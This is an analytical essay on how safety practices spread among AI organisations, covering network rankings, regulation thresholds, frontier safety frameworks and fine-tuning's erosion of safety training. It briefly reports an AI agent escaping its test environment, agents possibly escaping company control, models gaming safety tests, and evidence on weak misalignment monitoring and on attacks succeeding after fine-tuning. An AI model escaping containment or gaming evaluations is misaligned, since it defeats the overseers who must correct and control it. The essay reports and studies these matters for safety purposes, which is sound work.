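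Cen and colleagues removed competitive links before they ranked organisations. A funder can therefore use their map to find hubs for coverage, inheritance and terms of access, but it is little help with copying, which depends on links between rivals.

### Five measures, four leaders

| Measure | What gives an organisation a high score | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Many recorded links | Google (1,345) | NVIDIA (1,163) |
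| Betweenness | Lying on many of the shortest paths between others | Google (0.163) | NVIDIA (0.120) |
| PageRank | Links from organisations that score highly themselves | OpenAI (0.051) | NVIDIA (0.044) |
| Two-step descendants | Reaching many organisations in two steps along the direction of the links | NVIDIA (1,817) | Google (1,773) |
| SpringRank | A position far upstream | TSMC (1.60) | Groq (1.41) |

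TSMC's score uses supply links only, while the other scores in the table also include investments, partnerships and some other ties. Google probably has fewer than 1,345 partners, because the map stores a partnership as two links, one in each direction.

PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, scores a node by the share of time someone would spend there if they followed links at random and occasionally jumped to a random node. The map's links run from supplier to customer and from investor to company, so following them tends to lead to where goods and money arrive. OpenAI's lead therefore probably reflects how much it receives from well-connected companies. The supply data fit this reading. NVIDIA, which mostly sells, has 275 supply links and a PageRank of 0.011, while OpenAI has only slightly more links, 311, and three times the score. Finding the companies that others depend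 on would require running the calculation with the links reversed.

The large companies differ little in their number of two-step descendants, the organisations they reach in two steps. IBM has 28% as many links as Google but 87% as many two-step descendants, because a company that supplies one hub reaches everyone that hub supplies. On supply links alone, Google has 1,019 two-step descendants, Amazon 1,018 and NVIDIA 1,017, so NVIDIA's overall lead depends on other ties, such as its investments.

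SpringRank treats each supply link as a spring that tries to hold the supplier one level above its customer. It assigns each organisation i a height s_i so as to minimise

Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − 1)²

where w_ij is the number of supply links from i to j. In a simple chain of three companies, the heights are exactly one apart. Two companies that supply each other equally end up level. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for NVIDIA and others, comes out on top, and the United States government is at the bottom, as a buyer. But a company can be far upstream without being important. Crusoe and GMI Cloud, two fairly small providers of computing power, rank third and fourth. When Cen and colleagues kept only supply links that involve models, the leader was Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers.

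The choice of measure matters less for a funder who can support only a few companies, because Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are the top five by degree, betweenness and PageRank, though in different orders.

### How the search shaped the rankings

The 15 companies with the most links are all among the 36 names the search began with, as are the 15 with the most supply links. Cen and colleagues deliberately chose large model providers, so these companies may well be the real hubs. But TSMC had no searches of its own, so its links could enter the map only through documents found in searches for other companies. Comparisons among the 36 are safer, except those involving Google, which had twice as many searches as OpenAI or NVIDIA because the researchers searched for Google AI and DeepMind separately and later merged them.

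The searches were also in English and ran from San Francisco, so they probably undercount links among Chinese companies. Unannounced contracts are missing. About 80% of the monthly entries are based on a single document.

These problems affect the estimate of concentration too. The best-connected tenth of companies holds about 80% of the ties between companies, but it includes some 368 companies, far too many to call hubs. Cen and colleagues also use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the companies' squared shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same index. For example, ten companies with equal shares have an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and 1 / 0.1 = 10.

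| Part of the industry | Companies | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| All ties between companies | 3,677 | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 38 |

Hardware is the most concentrated part of the industry, so a small number of grants would have the most effect there if ties were a good measure of influence. Each company's share is its share of recorded ties, and Cen and colleagues expect shares of revenue to be more concentrated. They also report that concentration is rising, but the evidence is mixed. The share held by the top tenth of companies has risen since late 2023, but they report that the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same level of concentration has risen too, which suggests that concentration is falling.

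A clustering algorithm put DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei in one cluster and OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle in another, but about 55% of all links on the map cross between clusters. A single list of hubs would be a poor guide if the clusters were isolated from each other. In hardware, NVIDIA has links to the most organisations outside its own cluster, with 165, followed by AMD with 48.

### Suppliers that customers can't replace

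Counting links doesn't show how hard a supplier is to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC uses those machines to make NVIDIA's processors. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but moving a chip design from one manufacturer to another can take a year or more.

Neither TSMC nor ASML stands out in a count of links. TSMC has 158 supply links in the ranking it tops, less than half the 330 of US federal agencies, which mostly buy. The examples Cen and colleagues give of ASML's ties concern Mistral AI, a French model developer in which ASML invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%. A count of links gives that investment the same weight as ASML's sale of machines that no other company can make.

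Suppose one supplier sells machines to three chip makers and has no rival. Each chip maker sells to 100 AI developers, and each developer buys from only one chip maker. A distributor rents computing power to the same 300 developers, but it has many rivals, and 95% of its customers could switch to one of them within a month.

| | Supplier | Distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct customers | 3 | 300 |
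| Developers it reaches | 300 | 300 |
| Developers in difficulty if it closes | 300, as machines wear out | 15 |

Measured by degree, the distributor is 100 times as important as the supplier. Multiplying each one's number of customers by the share that couldn't switch gives 15 for the distributor and 3 for the supplier, so the distributor still ranks higher. The supplier's importance appears only when we also include the developers who depend on its customers.

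Whether the safety budget should go to the supplier depends on what the money is for. The supplier can't monitor misuse, because its machines don't show what anyone does with an AI model. The distributor could monitor it, at least until its careless customers leave. Protection against sabotage or theft of designs does more good at the supplier, because nobody could replace it. The supplier also has more power to set terms, since customers that refuse them can't buy elsewhere.

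### Small maintainers

Some organisations with few links and little money also have a wide reach. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine had become about half a second slower. The cause was a back door in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that most versions of Linux include. A single volunteer had maintained the tool for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning that volunteer's trust, then added the back door to an official release. Freund found it before it reached most servers.

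A map built from business news would probably miss such a person, because volunteers rarely announce partnerships. Cen and colleagues also removed individuals from their rankings.

Unsloth held a similar position within AI in 2026. It is a community account on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share AI models, and it publishes versions of other people's models that are compressed or ready for further training. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by the analysis firm Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth third as a source of derivatives (models made by adapting an existing one), behind Alibaba's Qwen and Google and ahead of Meta. The comparison with XZ Utils is about reach and implies no wrongdoing. If a conversion introduced a fault, thousands of later models could contain it, even if the original developer had tested its model perfectly.

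A month of security work for a volunteer or a small team costs much less than a testing programme at a large laboratory. This may be the cheapest way to protect many organisations at once, but a funder would have to look for such projects in lists of software dependencies, because they won't appear in business news.

### Families of models and volume of use

Alibaba ranks only thirteenth on the map, with 221 links, about a sixth of Google's total. It drops out of the top 15 when only supply links count. Yet according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, the share of new derivatives based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Anyone can download and adapt an open model without signing a contract, so the business press doesn't report the connection.

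A funder who had picked a hub by this measure in 2024 might have chosen badly. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% that August and later fell to 11%. Older derivatives of Meta's models remain available, but a safeguard in Meta's next model would reach fewer new derivatives.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own. The other 128 descend from those two, so a fault in either had many more ways to spread than a fault in any of the remaining 16.

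Some lines of descent in the data run to nearly 40 generations, but people seldom download the distant descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, found that only 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original. Most of a base model's influence on what people download therefore comes through the model itself or models adapted directly from it.

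Even a single adaptation can weaken the original developer's control over a model. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases in which one model descended from another. The changes were usually from restrictive to permissive licences, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. The descendant's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's. These findings come from labels that developers filled in themselves and do not measure changes in the models' behaviour.

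Use is also far more uneven than the number of models suggests. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a later report from the company, says 1.5% of the site's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Small models, with under 1 billion parameters, account for 83% of all downloads so far. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images from Falconsai, a developer far from the top of the map.

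Alibaba leads in both downloads and derivatives, but its lead is much larger in downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, about seven times the 418 million for Google's, with 227 million for Meta's in 2026. Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, less than twice Google's 82,506, though Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same model every time it starts, while someone who downloads a model once may run it for years. Neither measure covers closed models such as OpenAI's, which customers use on the company's servers without downloading them.

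### Position in the network

Some network theorists argue that a node's surroundings matter more than its number of links. In *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010) sorted nodes into shells. They removed every node with one link, then kept removing nodes left with one link or none until no such nodes remained. The removed nodes formed the first shell. The researchers then did the same for two links, then three, and so on. The last nodes left are the core.

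A company with 50 customers who deal with nobody else is in the first shell, because the pruning removes all its customers and leaves it with no links. Five laboratories that are each linked to the other four are in the fourth shell. Kitsak and colleagues simulated the spread of infections through real networks, including 3.4 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal and patients in Swedish hospitals. When an infection started from a single node, that node's shell predicted the size of the outbreak better than its number of links did. Many hubs on the edge of the network spread the infection poorly.

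When the infection started from several nodes at once, however, the best-connected nodes did better than those in the innermost shells, because core nodes sit close together and infect the same people. A group of hubs or core nodes with no direct links between them worked best. Choosing such a group suits a practice that spreads after one contact, such as a warning about a new attack. For practices that people adopt only after seeing two adopters, the trial with Malawian farmers suggests choosing seeds with shared contacts instead, since these seemed to help.

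A dense group can also be less influential than it looks. *Core-like groups result in invalidation of identifying super-spreader by k-shell decomposition* (2014) found real networks in which even nodes in the innermost shell spread poorly. Start-ups that all partner with one another but have few links to anyone else might be an example.

Shells aren't useful for interpreting the AI race model either, because in networks grown by Barabási and Albert's rule, with two links for each newcomer, the pruning puts practically every player in the second shell. The simulated hubs are therefore never on the edge of the network, whereas some real hubs are, so the simulations may overstate what a typical hub can do.

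Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal would break a network into small pieces. They argue that the same nodes are the best ones to vaccinate against a disease and the best ones from which to spread information. They score node i by

CI(i) = (k_i − 1) × Σ_j (k_j − 1)

where k is a node's number of links and the sum covers all nodes at a chosen distance from i. They remove the node with the highest score, recalculate and repeat.

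At a distance of one step, the sum covers direct neighbours. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, of whom 45 have no other links and five have one other link each. The hub scores 49 × 5 = 245. A small firm has only three links, but each is to a hub with 50 links, so it scores 2 × 3 × 49 = 294 and outranks the first hub. XZ Utils was in much the same position as the small firm, since a few Linux distributors carried it to a huge number of machines.

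Morone and Makse tested the method on a network of Twitter users. Removing the users it picked broke the network up completely, while removing the same number by other rankings, including number of links, left 30% to 70% of the network in one piece. Many of the hubs were linked to one another, so removing one more did little to break up the network. The method is exact only for networks with few loops, and the AI industry has many. For example, Microsoft invested in the technology group G42, which helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft.

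The formula also doesn't account for whether customers can find a new supplier. In the earlier contrast, the supplier without a rival scores 2 × 3 × 100 = 600. The distributor scores 299 × 300 × 1 = 89,700, because each of its 300 customers has one other link, to a chip maker. By this formula, removing the distributor cuts many more paths, but most of its customers would replace it within a month.

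The most direct challenge to focusing on hubs comes from *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011), which asks how many nodes an outsider must steer to move a whole network from any state to any other. These are called driver nodes. To find them, one selects as many links as possible so that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Any node that no selected link points to is a driver. In a chain of four companies, each supplying the next, steering the first is enough. If one company supplies three others, only one of its three links can be selected, so the outsider must steer the supplier and two of its customers.

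In the networks studied, driver nodes tended not to be hubs. Networks with few links and large hubs needed the most drivers. To control a network of ownership ties among 7,253 US companies, an outsider would have to steer 82% of the companies.

A safety funder needs much less than full control, so this argument against concentrating on hubs is weaker than it sounds. The supplier with three customers can't control them fully because it pushes them all at once and can't move one up and another down. A funder who wants all three to become safer doesn't need to move them in different directions, so pushing the supplier might be enough.

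The result also depends on whether the model assigns the changing quantities to nodes or to links. Liu and colleagues assumed that each node has a single state that affects all its neighbours. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) assigned the quantities to links instead, and found that driver nodes tended to be hubs with many outgoing links. The second model seems to better fit a supplier that negotiates a separate contract with each customer.

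## Have rules and pledges aimed at the leading AI developers changed what others do?

The main laws on advanced AI models select companies by the computing power used in training and, in the United States, by revenue. Legislators have not used the number of links a company has, or any other measure of network position, as their main test. The current tests almost certainly cover Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are hubs, but they miss other hubs.

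### Whom the laws select

The European Union's AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to it if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add models that took fewer. Developers must test these models against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the Act's timetable, these duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine these developers began in August 2026.

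California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Every developer above it must publish a report with each new frontier model (one of the most advanced models) and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

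New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The version lawmakers first passed covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the final version adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the larger of which is 0.015% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

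| Law | Status in December 2026 | What puts a developer in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for these models | A model trained with over 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | A model trained with over 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 1, 2027 | The same as in California |

TSMC and ASML earn far more than $500 million a year, but they train no such models, so all three laws leave them out. The case of Alibaba is more surprising. Developers adapt its Qwen models more than any others, yet its largest open model of April 2025 fell below both computing thresholds. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

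6 × (parameters active for each token) × (tokens of training text)

where a token is a word or part of one. Alibaba reported 22 billion active parameters and about 36 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 4.8 × 10^24 operations. That is just under half the EU's threshold and about a twentieth of California's.

One provision of the EU law comes close to counting links. When the Commission decides whether to add a model to the tier, it can consider the model's reach, and it presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But people can download an open model without registering, so even this test could miss Qwen.

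Computing power appeals to regulators partly because they can track it. Caputo (2025) notes that the resources going into a large training run roughly predict how capable the model will be, so governments can prepare before the model exists, and that the rules fall on the large companies best able to bear them. The prediction gets worse if developers find other ways to make models more capable. California's law partly addresses this by also counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

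### Regulating companies or regulating uses

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. A good reason is that a developer can cause harm without selling anything. Thieves might steal a model before its release, or AI agents working inside the company might escape its control, and a rule about products would apply to neither. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the second danger, which the evaluation group METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

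One argument for regulating uses of AI is that the same model may write jokes in one product and suggest drug doses in another. Rules for medical software can cover every supplier, however small and whichever model it uses, without burdening developers of joke-writing software or slowing basic research.

Regulating large developers concentrates the effort on a few companies, while regulating uses spreads it across many. Suppose 300 firms build products on one developer's model. An inspector might find a fault that all 300 products share by visiting the developer once, but would have to visit the 300 firms to catch one that has switched off its monitoring. The EU's AI Act regulates both large developers and high-risk uses.

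Selecting the right companies achieves little if the law requires little of them. According to the advocacy group ARI, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks of frontier AI. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it, and lets them decide most of what it contains. An alternative described in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, is a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts.

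### Who adopted a safety framework, and when

The frontier safety frameworks that California now requires began as voluntary documents. In them, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later.

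| Date | Companies that published a framework |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024, days before the Seoul pledge | Google DeepMind |
| Rest of 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| Early 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI |

By METR's count, 12 companies had published by March 2025. Eight others had signed but not published, including Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

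For most of the 12 companies, the Seoul pledge to governments seems to explain the timing of their frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. If companies had simply been copying Anthropic, their frameworks would probably have appeared gradually, starting with its closest rivals. The first three fit this pattern, but only two more companies published in the eight months after the pledge, and then seven did so around the deadline.

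Even the early frameworks don't clearly show that other companies copied Anthropic. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and METR, under an earlier name, was promoting this kind of framework at the time. A company that published one in December 2023 might have been following Anthropic, the government or METR.

Copying is easier to see in the frameworks' contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set levels of dangerous ability and matched safeguards to them, though each used its own names for the levels. Governments had asked for frameworks of this kind, but the leading companies had already worked out their form. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge then committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them.

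The copying did not go very far. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already in those frameworks would have scored 52%, 17 percentage points more than the top scorer. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said at what level of ability they would pause development. Writing a plan takes fairly little effort, but promising to stop is the kind of demanding practice that people in the contagion models adopt only after several others have.

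*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) found a similar gap. It scored 16 companies on eight pledges from 2023, on matters such as testing, security and research. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores counted only what companies disclosed, so some may have had good security that they didn't disclose. But undisclosed security can't serve as an example to other firms.

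The EU later added pressure with a code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories by August 2025, and reports that Meta declined to sign. Mistral AI also signed, although it had missed the Seoul deadline. A law in its main market seems to have influenced Mistral more than other companies' examples had over two years.

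### How a leader can influence its rivals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic aims to show that careful practices are possible and then use competition to make rivals adopt them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

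Competition for researchers is a more plausible way for safety practices to spread among AI companies than copying whoever earns the most. A laboratory can lose money on a safety practice and still lead its rivals to adopt it if the practice attracts researchers they want to hire. But Amodei's account comes from the company that benefits from it, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals. Mowshowitz, a commentator who often writes about AI safety, also worries that candidates may mention a practice partly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

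The kind of influence in Amodei's example works on companies that compete to hire the same few thousand people. It is unlikely to reach a small firm that adapts a Qwen model, because that firm has probably never lost a candidate to Anthropic.

Legislation can reach such firms. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The law required every large frontier developer in California to adopt a practice that Anthropic had started. New York then moved towards California's version, which made its own rules more lenient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws, the EU code and the Seoul pledge all include risk assessment, risk mitigation and public disclosure of safety plans, though they differ on what they regulate. This is better evidence than the dates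 of the voluntary frameworks that a leader's practice can spread, but it spread because governments made it compulsory.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some developers have reserved the right to lower their standards if a competitor does. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, on the grounds that it would add little to a danger another developer had already created.

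That reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same help may add little risk. The risk of accidents, however, can grow with each unsafe system. If one system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a second developer relaxes its safeguards until its system has an independent 10% chance too, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 19%.

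The clauses could also make careless practices spread more easily than careful ones. In the earlier example of five laboratories, each adopted a costly practice only after half of its rivals had, so a funder had to persuade two of them before the rest would follow. If four careful laboratories all have clauses like OpenAI's, one reckless release by the fifth could allow all four to relax their safeguards. The promised checks might prevent this, but each developer would carry them out itself.

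According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments in the past two years. Anthropic's change is especially relevant because other companies had modelled their frameworks on its policy or written similar ones. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, says the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also criticises the company for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

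California's law may have encouraged the second change. A developer that must follow whatever framework it publishes has a reason to promise less in that framework than in its voluntary policy. Legislators could avoid this by setting minimum standards, but then they would have to decide what those standards should be.

### A proposal for shared limits

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) noted in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Both were reacting to a wave of incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved, so neither was necessarily copying the other. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped from its test environment. The company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much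 smarter than people AI can get*).

That cost is one of OpenAI's arguments for common rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, an organisation to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

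They suggested perplexity as a measure of ability. It shows how well a model predicts text, and the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so a limit would stop developers from going below some number. The quantity inside the exponential is called the loss.

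The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On November 23, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his call for these limits. Pachocki also published OpenAI's record on the measure since GPT-3.5. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own record. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as responding in kind and offers to collaborate on shared measures.

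This is one of the clearest cases of copying in the industry, because Kaplan gives Pachocki's article as the reason for publishing figures that laboratories rarely share. Anthropic published them less than two weeks after Stanciuc's report. But Anthropic copied a disclosure, and neither company has yet accepted a particular limit, which would be far more expensive.

Kaplan also has doubts about using loss as the measure, because it is taken after the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Suppose a rule barred models from going below a perplexity of 5, and a developer's model had reached 5.1. The developer could stop the first stage there and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, and the final system could be much more capable without breaking the rule. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would miss much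 of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning. Laws that use computing power as the measure have much the same problem unless they also count the later training, as California's does.

### How good is the practice that others might copy?

If other developers did copy the leaders, the benefit would depend on how well the leaders manage risk. Anthropic is a useful case because it has allowed outsiders to examine its reasoning. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The argument was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that had gone unnoticed, and that if they did, the company was somewhat likely to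 limit the harm.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

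This matters for spreading safety practice because a rival can copy Anthropic's monitoring but can't rely on its own models being as limited as Anthropic's July models. Those limits won't protect Anthropic for long either. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

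METR had similar complaints about Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied partly on other evidence because it found Anthropic's inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

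The reviews have weaknesses too. The October review was fairly brief and rested entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. It criticizes Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Amodei has compared this arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

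According to Cotra, researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and training may teach a model to do well on the tests without making it safer. So even if other companies copied the format of Anthropic's risk reports and had outsiders review them, they might still not know how dangerous their systems are.

They would also have to work from incomplete information. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove details that could speed up other developers. A rival that wants to judge or imitate Anthropic's practice can't see that evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep it hidden.

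## Does safety built into an upstream model reach the products made from it?

Thousands of firms that ignore what the leading laboratories do could still inherit a hub's safety training by building on its model. But many firms change the model before they sell anything, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples, such as legal questions or customer-service messages. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the refusals that the hub trained into the model depend on those weights.

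### How much safety training survives fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the new examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on each of two general question-and-answer datasets that contained nothing about safety, then tested them with 440 unsafe requests. All four resulting models complied with substantially more of the requests than the original models had. When the researchers instead trained one model on its own answers to the training questions, its compliance rose far less, so new content seems to do more damage than the retraining process.

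These two models may have had little safety training to lose. Fraser and colleagues describe them as instruction-tuned but link to the versions that Meta and Mistral AI released without instruction tuning.

Studies of other models also found safety losses, but their size varied widely. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that the average success rate of attacks on five model families rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after fine-tuning. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, training on 5,000 real messages from a booking service cut strong refusals from an average of 42.6% to single digits. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that a Llama model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of risky medical requests, compared with 61.2% for one medical version of it, UltraMedical, and 4.8% for another.

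Different tests can also give opposite results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical's training consistently improved safety, while three other families of medical models became less safe. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that a model often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. Part of the disagreement comes from how safety is measured. According to Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models sometimes answer unsafe requests with nonsense, which automated judges can't score reliably. Chance also affects the results. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, two runs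 of the same training with different random starting points produced models that complied with 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests.

I think some of the effect of a hub's safety training usually survives in the products built from its model, but nobody can tell how much without testing the finished model. A firm that checks only whether its product works may miss a loss of safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that compliance with unsafe requests rose fourfold in some settings, and that general ability scores didn't track the change. In *SPQR* (2025), adapted models often followed instructions at least as well as before while harmful behaviour returned.

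More serious changes seem to be rarer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines how training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave across many unrelated ones. This happened consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training earlier prevented the misbehavior and kept over 90% of the performance on the narrow task.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that a supplier's safety training survived fine-tuning better when its safety examples were less similar to the customer's data. But a supplier with hundreds of customers can't choose examples that differ from all the data those customers might use.

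Suppliers can also provide a repair. *SafeGene* describes a reusable add-on that cut the average success rate of attacks to 28.4%, below the original level, with almost no change in accuracy on the customers' tasks. A hub could produce such an add-on once for many customers, but each customer would have to install it and check the result. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, because it exists only in that developer's version. Some repairs take seconds and need only the altered model and earlier versions for comparison. Others repeat the fine-tuning with extra safeguards, which requires the customer's training data.

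### What customers know about the models they use

A firm can more easily decide what to test if it knows how earlier developers trained the model. On Hugging Face, that information is supposed to be in the model card, a page describing the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site. All but two had a card, and 85% stated a licence, but the safety information was much less consistent. Cards from Google and Meta used more safety-related terms than those for Alibaba's widely adapted Qwen models. Counting terms is a crude measure, because a developer can mention many risks in a card without explaining how it tested for them.

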